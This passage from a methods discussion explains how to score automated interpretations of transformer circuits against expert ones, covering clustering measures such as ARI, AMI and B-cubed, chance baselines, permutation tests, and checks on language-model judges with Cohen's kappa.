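Some of that is luck. With so few heads, a random grouping will line up with the expert groups to some extent, and for random groups of 7, 9 and 2 heads the mutual information averages 0.49 bits, more than a third of what position supplies. Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, set out alongside related measures, subtracts this amount in the same way as the ARI:

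AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (H − E[MI])

E[MI] is the average mutual information for random groupings of the same sizes, and H is the maximum possible mutual information. There are several conventions for H. One uses the average of the two groupings' entropies, and another uses the larger entropy. A grouping's entropy is the number of bits needed to identify a component's group. For position alone, using the average gives an AMI of 0.61, and using the larger entropy gives 0.44. A paper that reports an AMI without its convention omits important information, at least when one grouping is much coarser than the other.

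Scores for circuits need the chance correction. In an earlier paper, the same three researchers (Nguyen, Epps and Bailey, 2009) found that the average score of random groupings is not constant, and that it varies more when there are few items per group. They found a similar effect in the Rand index. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has three heads per group and its counterpart in Pythia-160M has two, so both are very exposed to this problem.

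The advantage of AMI is that large groups dominate it less. The 40 value fetchers account for 88 per cent of the expert pairs in entity tracking but only 29 per cent of the entropy of the expert grouping, so a system can't do well by getting that group right and ignoring the rest. However, AMI is the hardest of these scores to explain in terms of heads in the right or wrong place, and like the ARI it ignores token positions unless the evaluator restricts the shuffles.

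Amigó and colleagues also point out that people often find a "rag bag" useful, meaning a group for items that fit nowhere else, and mind an odd item less there than in a clean group. The volunteers agreed with this in 38 of 40 judgements. Measures based on entropy can't reflect this preference, because adding an odd item raises a group's entropy by an amount that depends only on the group's size, not on how mixed it already was.

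In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016) describe the best uses of ARI and AMI as an open problem and note that people often report both. Reporting both seems sensible for circuits, since a large gap between the two scores usually means that agreement differs between the large and small groups.

### Scoring each component in turn

B-cubed works from the point of view of a single component. Its precision is the share of components in its automated group, itself included, that belong to its expert group. Its recall is the share of its expert group that ended up in its automated group. The evaluator averages each over all components and usually combines the averages P and R into one number:

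F = 2PR / (P + R)

In the position-only grouping, head 9.9, a name mover, is in a group of nine heads. Three of the nine, including 9.9, are name movers, so the head's precision is 3/9. The group contains all the name movers, so the head's recall is 1. Averaged over the 18 heads, precision is 0.49 and recall is 1, which gives an F of 0.66.

The main advantage is keeping precision and recall separate. A grouping with a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 1 must be too coarse, but we can't determine from its ARI of 0.40 whether it is too coarse or too fine.

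B-cubed was also the only family of measures in Amigó and colleagues' comparison that satisfied all four of their principles. It meets the rag bag principle by penalizing an unrelated head less for joining a mixed group than a clean one. On an 18-head circuit, adding an unrelated head lowers average precision by 0.09 if the group is four related heads, and by 0.06 if it is four unrelated heads. B-cubed also ranks the earlier example correctly, with an F of 0.96 when one S-inhibition head is split from its group and 0.94 when both two-head groups are split.

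It does not correct for chance, and small groups make this worse because each component counts as correctly grouped with itself. The table gives the four scores for three groupings of the indirect-object heads that can be made without any analysis.

| Grouping of the 18 heads | Component assignment accuracy | ARI | AMI (average entropy) | B-cubed F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
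| Every head alone | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| By token position only | 56% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

An F of 0.50 for a system that grouped nothing is a poor starting point, so anyone who reports B-cubed on circuits of this size should also report the value for random groupings. B-cubed also averages over components, which gives the 40 value fetchers 63 per cent of the weight in entity tracking. That is less than in the ARI, but enough for one large group to hide errors in three small ones.

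### Components with no group, or with several

All the formulas so far assume that the expert and automated groupings each put every component in exactly one group. For the automated grouping, Haklay and colleagues state in the prompt that every component must go into a cluster. A head whose experiments showed nothing clear is therefore still assigned to a cluster, where it may be the only head that doesn't belong.

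In attribution graphs, by contrast, both people and automated systems leave many features out. Patel and colleagues compared their system with 15 graphs that people had annotated. On average, people sorted 33.7 features per graph into 6.6 groups. The automated system grouped 26.9 features when given only the 50 most influential ones and 207.5 when given the whole graph, but the number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. Most of the extra features went into existing groups. Patel and colleagues scored how recognizable the groups were, not whether they had the same members as the human ones, so they didn't have to decide how to treat ungrouped features.

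Counting "ungrouped" as a group, the most natural way to handle components left out of every group, inflates the score. Suppose that a graph has 585 features, that experts group 34 of them, and that a system groups 48 different ones. The two sides then agree on the 503 features that neither grouped, so component assignment accuracy is at least about 86 per cent. Treating each ungrouped feature as a group of one doesn't help, since the same 503 features still match. A better method is to score only the components that the experts grouped, count any that the system left out as errors, and report separately how many others the system added. Without these measures, a system could score well by grouping very little or by grouping everything.

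Conversely, a component can belong to several groups, as heads 11.23 and 12.23 do in entity tracking. The overlap disappears if the evaluator counts a head separately at each token position, and the position-only figure of 59 out of 64 depends on this rule. An evaluator whose list omits positions needs a measure that allows overlap.

Amigó and colleagues extended B-cubed for this purpose. For two components, it compares the number of automated groups that they share with the number of expert groups that they share:

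pair precision = min(shared automated, shared expert) / shared automated

pair recall = min(shared automated, shared expert) / shared expert

Heads 11.23 and 12.23 are together in two expert groups, the position transmitters and the structure readers. If a system groups them together only once, pair precision is 1 and pair recall is 1/2. The evaluator then averages these values over pairs and components, as in ordinary B-cubed. When no groups overlap, the result equals the ordinary B-cubed score.

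Amigó and colleagues tried extended B-cubed on a competition in which systems had to sort web pages about different people with the same name. They added a deliberately useless "cheat" answer to the real entries. Extended B-cubed scores separated it from the real systems, but the competition's official measures did not. Extended B-cubed has no correction for chance. Horta and Campello (2015) developed a chance-corrected measure that also handles overlapping groups and equals the ARI when there is no overlap.

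### How much a few components can prove

Each head accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score on the acronym circuit and 5.6 on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Scores this coarse can be high by chance, so the evaluator runs a permutation test, shuffling the components as before and counting how often a random grouping scores at least as high as the system did. If that happens in fewer than 5 per cent of shuffles, evaluators conventionally consider chance an unlikely explanation.

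For a system that returns groups of the same sizes as the experts', exact counts give the following:

| Circuit | Score | Share of random groupings that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 6/8 (75%) | 10% |
| Acronyms | 7/8 (88%) | 1.8% |
| Greater-than | 10/12 (83%) | 6.7% |
| Greater-than | 12/12 (100%) | 0.2% |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small, shuffled within positions | 14/18 (78%) | 7.8% |
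| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small, shuffled within positions | 15/18 (83%) | 1.8% |

On greater-than, only a perfect score passes the test with groups of those sizes, because 11 out of 12 is impossible. Sorting by component type is enough to get a perfect score, so no score on this circuit is real evidence that a system has analysed anything. The acronym test is also too generous because it ignores position, which on a coarse reading already places seven of the eight heads correctly.

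A grouping can pass the test without being close to the experts' grouping, because passing means only that the two are related in some way.

Automated systems also give different answers from one run to the next. Haklay and colleagues analysed the components of each circuit three times and grouped each set of descriptions five times, which gave fifteen groupings per circuit, and they report substantial variation between runs. The fifteen are not independent, since each batch of five starts from the same descriptions. If σ_D² is the variance between sets of descriptions and σ_G² is the variance between groupings of one set, the variance of the average score is

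σ_D²/3 + σ_G²/15

Grouping the same descriptions more often would shrink only the second term. If most of the variation comes from the descriptions, fifteen groupings are little more informative than three, and reducing that variation requires repeating the experiments on the components, which takes the most resources.

Averaged scores need a small change to the permutation test. The evaluator should shuffle the expert labels once, score all fifteen groupings against those shuffled labels, average the scores, and then repeat with a new shuffle. If the labels were shuffled separately for each grouping, chance differences would cancel out in the average, and an ordinary result would look exceptional.

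## Scoring whether groups are named the same way

Naming agreement is harder to measure than grouping agreement because it requires deciding whether two descriptions mean the same thing, not just counting the heads that two groups share. Haklay and colleagues use a language model to make that decision. Other researchers use rating scales, fixed lists of roles or automatic measures of text similarity, and the same description can score well on one of these and badly on another.

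Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers, is a good test case. Haklay and colleagues publish both the experts' description of the name movers and their own system's account of this head. The system labeled the head a "human recipient identification" mechanism, and its account has a one-sentence summary and a longer list of findings.

| Claim | Expert description | Automated description |
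|---|---|---|
| The head attends to the recipient's name | Yes | Yes |
| It makes that name more likely as the next word | Yes, by copying it | Yes |
| S-inhibition heads steer it away from the subject | Yes | Not mentioned |
| It acts at "to" after an action verb | Not mentioned | Yes |
| It fails on companies and other non-human entities | Not mentioned | Yes, in the longer version |
| It carries structural information, not the identity of a name | No, because it copies the name | Yes, in the longer version |

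The two descriptions agree on the main role. They conflict in the last row, where the automated description is probably wrong, since Wang and colleagues found that this head does copy names. The claims about verbs and non-human entities could be true, but the expert description doesn't cover them.

### How the forced choice works

The judge is GPT-5, an OpenAI model. For each automated description, the procedure is:

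1. The judge receives the automated description and all the expert descriptions for that circuit (six for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small).
2. It picks the expert description that matches best.
3. The evaluator checks whether the pick belongs to the group in which the experts put the component.

The judge can pick the same expert description for several automated ones. Haklay and colleagues run the procedure separately on the descriptions of single components and the descriptions of whole groups, which gives two scores.

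Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose own description leads the judge to the right expert group:

component functionality accuracy = (1/N) · Σ_c 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)]

Here N is the number of components, y(c) is the expert group of component c, and ŷ(c) is the group the judge picked. The bracket is 1 if the two groups are the same and 0 otherwise.

Cluster functionality accuracy uses the descriptions of groups. Every component in an automated group gets the judge's pick for that group, and the evaluator averages the share of correct components over the groups:

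cluster functionality accuracy = (1/m) · Σ_j (1/|K_j|) · Σ_{c in K_j} 1[ŷ_j = y(c)]

K_j is one of the m automated groups, |K_j| is its size, and ŷ_j is the judge's pick for it.

In the earlier example from the coloured-objects circuit, group A had six movers and five content gatherers, group B had five movers and two content gatherers, and group C had all nine induction/duplicate heads. If the judge matches A and B with the movers and C with the induction/duplicate heads, the score is (6/11 + 5/7 + 9/9)/3, or 75 per cent. No set of names could score higher with these groups, because A and B are mixed and each can match only one expert description. A low cluster functionality accuracy can therefore come from bad names or bad groups.

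The average also gives a group of one head as much weight as a group of 17. Suppose a system puts head 2.2 in its own group and correctly describes it as a previous token head, but puts the other 17 indirect-object heads together under a description that the judge also matches with the previous token heads. Only one of those 17 is a previous token head, so the score is (1 + 1/17)/2, or 53 per cent, even though only two of the 18 heads have the right name.

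The system that Haklay and colleagues built could not make this exact mistake, because it never groups heads from different token positions. But it could put each of the two previous token heads in its own group and name both correctly. It could then put the seven heads at the second mention of the subject in one group and the nine at the end of the sentence in another, and misname both groups completely. This answer would score 50 per cent, again with two heads right. Weighting each group by its size would solve the problem, because both answers would then score 11 per cent.

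### What guessing would score

Haklay and colleagues report no chance level for naming. The table gives three simple chance levels for component functionality accuracy, calculated from the published group lists. The position column is based on the same assumptions about token positions as the earlier table for grouping.

| Circuit | Random pick from all groups | Random pick from groups at the right token position | Always picking the largest group |
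|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 17% | 47% | 22% |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 14% | 43% | 29% |
| Greater-than | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Acronyms | 33% | 69% | 50% |
| Coloured objects | 33% | 67% | 41% |
| Entity tracking | 25% | 65% | 63% |

The position column is often the fairest comparison. The system has access to the position where each component acts, and many of the expert descriptions mention it, so a description that gave only the position could still let the judge narrow the options to a short list. On greater-than, sorting by component type can also give a perfect naming score, because only one of the two expert descriptions mentions attending to a token.

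Real judges don't pick evenly, so a better chance level uses the picks that the judge actually made:

chance = Σ_k p_k · q_k

Here p_k is the share of components in expert group k, and q_k is the share of descriptions that the judge matched with that group. The formula gives the average score we would get by shuffling the automated descriptions among the components. In entity tracking, if the judge matched 80 per cent of descriptions with the value fetchers, that group alone would contribute 0.80 × 0.63, or about 50 per cent, to this average.

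### Matches by elimination

The judge has no "none of these" option, so a description only has to be closer to the right answer than to the others. The description of head 9.9 passes easily because most of the other groups attend to something else, and the negative name movers lower the name's score. The result is the same even though the description makes a wrong claim about structural information and omits the link to the S-inhibition heads.

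A description that gives a completely false mechanism could also pass. If a system wrote that head 9.9 picks the recipient by comparing the genders of the two names, the name movers would still be the closest match. If a component has no clear function, none of the options matches an accurate description, but the judge still has to pick one.

One strength of the forced choice is that a vague description can't count as correct for every group. If a system described all 18 indirect-object heads as "helping the model output the right name", the judge would probably match all of them with the name movers, and only three would count as correct. A judge that compared each description only with its own expert text might give some credit to most of them.

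Adding a "none of these" option would catch many of the false matches, but overlapping expert descriptions need a different change. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with letting the rater mark every reasonable option, and argues that forced choice captures less information when more than one answer is reasonable. If a description fits both the negative name mover and the negative copy suppression head in Pythia-160M, a judge could mark both, and the evaluator could give half credit. Head 9.9 would still get full credit, since the name movers are the only reasonable option.

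### Grading descriptions on a scale

A judge can use a graded rubric to compare the automated description directly with the correct expert description. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score descriptions of small-transformer components whose roles are known in advance. The judge gives 2 for a correct description, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one, and the researchers then rescale the scores to between 0 and 1.

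They give an example of each score. Two come from a model that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x".

- **2:** An MLP layer detects whether the current letter is "x", and the automated description contains exactly that.
- **1:** An attention head averages this signal over all earlier positions. The automated description has the head computing the running fraction, which is right, but by attending mainly to the "x" positions, when it actually attends to all of them equally.
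- **0:** In a different model, a head counts how often the current letter has appeared so far. The automated description has it mostly preserving local information.

By this standard, the full description of head 9.9 should get 1, or half credit, because it gets the main role right and one detail wrong. The one-sentence summary might get 2 because it leaves out the claim about structural information. So the evaluator has to decide how much of a system's answer to show the judge, and report that decision.

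The scale's weakness is its middle score, which covers vague, incomplete or partly false descriptions. An average of 0.5 could mean that every description was partly right, or that half were perfect and half were wrong. Scoring each claim separately would give more detail. For head 9.9, the automated description covers two of the experts' three claims. The expert text supports two of the automated description's five claims, contradicts one and doesn't address the other two.

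A rubric also has no simple chance level, so the evaluator has to measure one by giving the judge descriptions of other components and seeing how much credit they get.

### Choosing from a fixed list of roles

Khan and colleagues also score a much simpler kind of name, one of five labels that their system assigns to each component. The evaluator counts exact matches, so no judge is necessary.

| Label | What the component does |
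|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of one input and gives a yes-or-no signal |
| Aggregator | Combines several positions into one quantity, such as a count |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another |
| Mapper | Transforms the input at each position separately |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals |

The system doesn't see the list until it has finished investigating every component, so the labels can't steer its hypotheses.

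Head 9.9 would be a router under both the expert and the automated descriptions, so it would get full credit. The label hides every disagreement between them. It also hides differences that the experts cared about, because the previous token heads copy content between positions as well and would have the same label as the name movers. (Strictly, the definition requires a router to choose its source by position, which doesn't quite fit a name mover. Khan and colleagues designed the labels for their own benchmark, not for transformers in general.)

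Exact matching is easy to run and repeatable, but like the forced choice, it needs a chance level. Guessing evenly among five labels scores 20 per cent. Mappers make up 72 of the 163 components in the benchmark, so always answering "mapper" scores 44 per cent. A system can do better without running any experiments by looking at the type of component. In this benchmark, every aggregator and router is an attention head, and all the others are MLP layers. Calling every attention head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper correctly labels 32 aggregators and 72 mappers, or 64 per cent of the components.

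### Measuring how similar two texts are

Before language models were good enough to act as judges, researchers often compared descriptions with a similarity formula. Some early work on neurons in image models used BERTScore to compare automatic descriptions with human ones. BERTScore uses a language model to turn every token into a vector that depends on the words around it, then finds the closest match for each token in the other text:

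R = (1/|x|) · Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j)

Here x_i and y_j are the token vectors of the expert and automated descriptions, scaled to length 1, and |x| is the number of tokens in the expert text. R is the recall. Precision P is the same calculation starting from the automated text, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R).

A simpler method turns each whole description into one vector and measures the angle between the two:

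cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

According to Feldhus and Kopf, several studies of neurons and learned features use cosine similarity as a sanity check or to test descriptions of features whose meaning is already known.

For head 9.9, shared words such as "recipient" and "attend" would raise the score under both formulas. The extra claims about verbs and human names would lower the BERTScore precision whether or not they were true.

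The bigger problem is that descriptions of opposite functions can be worded almost identically. "Raises the score of the name it attends to" and "lowers the score of the name it attends to" share eight of their nine words. The descriptions of the two copy suppression heads in Pythia-160M are also nearly identical. A competent judge should be able to distinguish the descriptions in each pair, but a similarity score might not separate them.

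Similarity scores also have no natural zero, because all the descriptions for one circuit use many of the same words. To address this, an evaluator could check whether the automated description is closer to the right expert description than to any other. This is a forced choice made by a formula instead of a judge, and it would have the same problem with elimination.

### Checking the judge against people

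The forced choice and the rubric both depend on the judge's accuracy, so someone has to check its decisions. People usually do this by rating a sample of the same descriptions without knowing which system wrote them.

Khan and colleagues asked two graduate students in computer science to do this. The students worked separately, using written definitions and examples of each score. They saw the correct role and the automated description, with model names hidden and the order randomized. The first round covered 110 component descriptions from two language models, and a later round covered 68 from four models.

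The simplest result to report is how often the judge and the person agree, but this can be misleading when most descriptions get the same rating. Suppose that a person and a judge each decide whether 100 automated descriptions match the experts':

| | Person: match | Person: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: match | 80 | 10 |
| Judge: no match | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 descriptions, which sounds good. But the judge accepted 90 of the 100 and the person accepted 85, so they would often agree even if their decisions were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the chance correction for groupings:

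κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is 0.85. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.90 × 0.85 for matches plus 0.10 × 0.15 for non-matches, which comes to 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The low kappa reflects a serious fault in the judge, which accepted 10 of the 15 descriptions that the person rejected. At these error rates, the judge would accept 94 per cent of right descriptions and 67 per cent of wrong ones, so a system with only half of its descriptions right would score about 80 per cent.

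A hundred ratings is also a small sample. The usual approximation gives this kappa a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.64, so even here we couldn't be sure that the judge was better than chance.

Kappa treats all disagreements alike, which is right for a forced choice, since picking the induction heads is no closer to "name mover" than picking the previous token heads. On a scale from 0 to 2, however, a disagreement between 1 and 2 is less serious than one between 0 and 2. Weighted kappa allows for this:

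κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij · o_ij) / (Σ w_ij · e_ij)

Here o_ij is the share of items that one rater scored i and the other j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that disagreement. In the linear version, the penalty is the distance between the two scores. Khan and colleagues used this version and found a kappa of 0.76 between judges and people on role descriptions. The quadratic version squares the distance, so small disagreements count even less relative to large ones.

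Weighting can hide many disagreements. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model judged how far sets of answers agreed in meaning. Its quadratically weighted kappa with human experts was 0.79, but it gave exactly the same score as they did only 66 per cent of the time. That could be good enough for ranking systems, but not for relying on the model's score for any single description.

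Correlation is an even weaker test of agreement, because a judge that always scored one point higher than people would correlate perfectly with them but never agree. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first step. It then calculates the judge's kappa with each of three people and compares the result with how well people agree with one another, which was 0.80 in its data.

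### Using more than one judge

Khan and colleagues have two judges, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, score every description, and they keep the lower score. They reason that giving credit to a false claim about a mechanism does more harm than marking down an incomplete one.

Keeping the lower of the two judges' scores makes the result stricter. Suppose each judge accepts 10 per cent of false descriptions and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1 per cent of the false descriptions, but at least one would reject 19 per cent of the correct ones. The combined score can also fall below either judge's average. For descriptions written by GPT-5.4, the judges averaged 0.48 and 0.58, and the combined score was 0.46. Such scores are therefore hard to compare with results from a single judge.

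Another option is a majority vote among three or more judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested this with three models that rated chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge and 0.56 for the worst. The main benefit of voting may therefore be protection against choosing a bad judge.

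A second judge also helps to detect self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own text. A judge that gives its own model high scores might just be lenient, so the evaluator has to compare how each judge scores all the systems. On role descriptions, Gemini scored text from three of the four models higher than GPT-5.4 did. It scored GPT-5.4's text 0.10 higher, Claude's 0.09 higher and its own 0.07 higher, which looks like leniency.

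The same judges also decided whether each system had worked out the overall task. GPT-5.4 rated its own model 0.06 higher than Gemini did, Gemini rated its own model 0.05 higher than GPT-5.4 did, and both gave Claude the same score. Khan and colleagues see no consistent self-preference because both judges ranked the systems in the same order. Their conclusion is fair for the ranking, but a small self-preference would produce this pattern of scores.

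Haklay and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they use GPT-5 to judge text written by a Claude model. However, GPT-5 can recall parts of the published indirect-object circuit, which is a different weakness in a judge.

### How reliable judges are at comparing explanations

Language-model judges seem to agree well with human experts on average. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. But that median covers many kinds of task, and matching explanations by meaning seems to be one of the harder ones.

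The clearest evidence comes from *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how well language models handle new Korean words. The judge and a human expert agreed on 91 per cent of single-word answers (kappa 0.85) but on 72 per cent of definitions (kappa 0.57). A description of what an attention head does is much more like a definition than a single word.

The study of replies to users with psychosis found a similar spread in agreement within one task. Kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, which is easy to check, and 0.34 for whether it embellished.

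Results were worse for explanations of legal decisions. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether passages from a court case were enough to explain its outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best "fair" (conventionally a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and different models often judged the same document differently. The study used only 30 documents, so the exact values are very uncertain.

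Some judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts check judges that scored proposed scientific laws. Kappa between judge and experts was 0.77 to 0.84 on three criteria, each within the range for pairs of experts. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests automated literature reviews, reports agreement of 0.65 between judge and experts and 0.70 among the experts. Because the experts agreed only slightly better with one another, a better judge might not have helped much.

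For descriptions of circuit components, the most direct evidence is the check by Khan and colleagues, which is encouraging. However, their judges compared each description with one short reference for a small artificial model. Haklay and colleagues' judge chooses among up to seven longer descriptions, some of which overlap, and their paper includes no human check of the judge's choices.

The evaluator could check this with little work by showing people the same automated descriptions and expert options, without the group names, and letting them choose a match or "none of these". The evaluator could also plant descriptions from a different circuit, such as one of a letter mover among those for the indirect-object heads. GPT-5 would have to match the letter mover with something, probably the name movers, because both copy what they attend to. The share of planted descriptions that people rejected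 would show how many of the judge's matches came from elimination.

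## Why grouping and naming scores diverge

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a system can score well on naming and badly on grouping, or the reverse. The four hypothetical answers below show how this can happen with the 18 indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small. Each answer contains one kind of fault.

### Four imperfect answers

Suppose a system describes every head correctly but puts each one in its own group. Cluster functionality accuracy is 100 per cent because every group has the right name. But component assignment accuracy is only 33 per cent and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 0, because the system hasn't grouped any heads together.

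A different system could reproduce the experts' six groups exactly but swap the descriptions of the name movers and the negative name movers. Its grouping would be perfect, but only four of the six groups would have the right description.

The duplicate token heads and the induction heads both detect that a name is repeated, so a third system might merge them into one group of seven. The best matching assigns this group to the four induction heads, and 15 of the 18 heads count as correctly placed. If the judge also picks the induction heads for the merged group, cluster functionality accuracy is (4/7 + 4)/5, or 91 per cent. If it picks the duplicate token heads, which fit the description "detects the repeated name" at least as well, the score is 89 per cent.

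Finally, a system could correctly describe head 10.7 as attending to the recipient's name and lowering that name's score, but group it with the name movers, which attend to the same name. Seventeen heads would be in the right group. Three of the four heads in the mixed group are name movers, so cluster functionality accuracy would be (3/4 + 5)/6, or 96 per cent.

| Answer | Groups | Component assignment accuracy | ARI | Cluster functionality accuracy | Component functionality accuracy |
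|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every head separate | 18 | 33% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Two names swapped | 6 | 100% | 1 | 67% | 72% or 100% |
| Two groups merged | 5 | 83% | 0.72 | 91% | 100% |
| One head misplaced | 6 | 94% | 0.89 | 96% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the system described each single head correctly, except in the case of the swapped names. There, the score is 72 per cent if the heads' own descriptions contain the same error, since five of the 18 are then wrong, and 100 per cent if the error appears only in the group names.

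### How mixed groups limit the naming score

Haklay and colleagues use component assignment accuracy for grouping and cluster functionality accuracy for naming, but the second score also depends on the grouping. As in the coloured-objects example, the judge can match a mixed group with only one expert description, so the group can't score above the share of its largest expert group:

highest possible cluster functionality accuracy = (1/m) · Σ_j max_k ( n_jk / |K_j| )

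Here m is the number of automated groups, |K_j| is the size of group j, and n_jk is the number of components in group j that belong to expert group k. In the merged group of seven, the largest share from any one expert group is 4/7, so no description of the merged group could score higher than that.

This limit is a version of purity, a common measure of grouping. Vlachos, in *Clustering Evaluation*, describes purity as the accuracy we get by labelling every group with the majority class of its members. Unlike ordinary purity, which weights all components equally, the limit above weights all groups equally.

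Cluster functionality accuracy inherits a well-known weakness from purity. Stanford NLP points out that high purity is easy to achieve with many groups, and that purity reaches 1 when every item is in its own group. Merging two expert groups lowers the highest possible naming score, but splitting one never does. Tuning a system on this score alone would therefore push it towards small groups.

The limit can also be high for a poor grouping. If a system sorts the 18 heads only by token position and names each group after the expert group most common in it, it scores (4/7 + 4/9 + 2/2)/3, or 67 per cent. The perfect grouping with swapped names got the same score. On entity tracking, the same approach of sorting by position could score 96 per cent.

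An evaluator can use the limit to tell whether a system lost points through grouping or naming. With the swapped names, the limit is 100 per cent and the score is 67, so all 33 missing points come from naming. With the merged groups, the limit is 91 per cent. If the judge picks the induction heads, the score is also 91, so all the missing points come from grouping.

Component functionality accuracy has no such limit, because the judge chooses separately for each head before grouping. Subtracting one naming score from the other does not isolate the effect of the grouping step, because the two scores use different weights. If the names are swapped throughout, component functionality accuracy is 72 per cent and cluster functionality accuracy is 67 per cent, although the same five heads are wrong in both. Weighting the groups by size removes this difference.

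### Coarser and finer groups

There is a good case for merging the duplicate token and induction heads, even though doing so counts as an error. Wang and colleagues themselves write that the induction heads "perform the same role" as the duplicate token heads, through a different mechanism.

They also have experimental evidence that the two kinds of head do similar work. They replaced the outputs of both kinds together with outputs from sentences with different position information. This reduced the gap between the logits for the two names by at least 88 per cent as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So together, the two kinds of head pass on where the repeated name first stood, not which name it was.

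Haklay and colleagues' clustering prompt instructs the system to form groups "based on their shared functions". Merging these heads would follow that instruction, but the experts separated them by mechanism. On the coloured-objects circuit, the same merger would have counted as correct.

The scores can show where the finer distinction was lost. Component functionality accuracy can still be 100 per cent if the descriptions of single heads include which token each head attends to. If those descriptions are only "detects the repeated name", the judge will probably match all seven with the same expert group, which would lower the score to 78 or 83 per cent.

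The merger also looks worse when we account for token position. These seven heads are all the heads at the second mention of the subject, so sorting by position alone would group them together. When we calculate the chance correction separately for each position, the ARI falls from 0.72 to 0.55.

A system can also divide heads more finely than the experts did. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the identity of the repeated name and one about its position. A system might split the four heads into two pairs by which signal seemed stronger. If the judge recognized both pairs as S-inhibition heads, the naming scores would stay at 100 per cent, but component assignment accuracy would fall to 89 per cent.

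### The same mechanism with the opposite effect

The negative name movers differ from the name movers mainly in whether they raise or lower a name's score. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative name movers' output, these heads placed the name they read among the top five tokens 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. Attention patterns alone may not distinguish the two groups.

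A system has to interpret its other experiments correctly to get the direction right. Haklay and colleagues tell their system that if replacing a head's output raises the probability of the right answer, the head had been lowering it. A system that consistently read this result backwards could swap the names of the two groups and still separate the groups perfectly. Grouping scores don't change when an error affects every member of a group in the same way.

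A system that ignored the direction altogether might merge all five heads and call them name movers. Its component assignment accuracy would be 89 per cent and its cluster functionality accuracy 92 per cent, far above the 67 per cent for the swapped names. That ranking is defensible, since the swap mislabels five heads and the merger only two. But the system that swapped the names did distinguish the two kinds of head, and fixing it may only require correcting how it interprets one experiment.

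### What a head responds to and what it changes

Some descriptions explain what makes a head act, while others explain its effect on the rest of the model. Two accurate descriptions of the same head can therefore look quite different to a judge.

McDougall and colleagues tested the two parts separately for head 10.7, which they describe as suppressing tokens that the model was about to copy. They removed everything from the head's output except what their account covers, and measured how much of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained:

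| What they kept | Effect that remained |
|---|---|
| Only output that lowers the score of the token the head reads | 81.1% |
| Only output from the earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts (the top 5%) | 95.2% |
| Only output that meets both conditions | 76.9% |

The account is fairly accurate on both parts, but a description with only one of them could mislead a judge. A judge could easily match "Attends to a name that the model is about to predict" with the name movers, while "Lowers the score of a name" points to the negative name movers.

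The S-inhibition heads have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that these heads put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second mention of the subject, but named them for their effect on other heads. They discovered this effect by replacing the four heads' signals to the name movers, which made the name movers attend more to the subject's first mention.

The system built by Haklay and colleagues has no tool for this experiment. Its patching tool measures changes in output token probabilities, and its attention tool runs on prompts without any patching. The system can therefore find that the S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and help the model answer correctly, but it can't directly measure how they change the name movers' attention.

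This should affect naming more than grouping, because all four heads would behave similarly. Suppose the system groups them correctly but describes them only as attending to the repeated name, and the judge matches this description with the duplicate token heads. Component assignment accuracy is still 100 per cent, but cluster functionality accuracy is 83 per cent and component functionality accuracy is 78 per cent. Better reasoning might help the system guess the missing effect, but a better tool would let it check that guess.

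### What gets lost between describing and grouping

In the grouping step of Haklay and colleagues' system, a language model receives the final description of each component with a summary of the evidence. It sorts the components into groups without running any experiments, and writes one to three sentences about the function that each group shares.

That makes an error like the misplacement of head 10.7 plausible. Its description would match those of the name movers on where the head acts and which name it attends to, and might differ only on whether it raises or lowers the name's score. A model grouping heads by similarity could put them together, and a summary of their shared function would then leave out the direction of their effect on the score.

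Grouping can also correct a mistake. Suppose a system misdescribes one of the S-inhibition heads but still groups it with the other three because the evidence for all four looks similar. If the group's description is right, it covers all four heads. Component functionality accuracy is then 94 per cent, and cluster functionality accuracy is 100 per cent.

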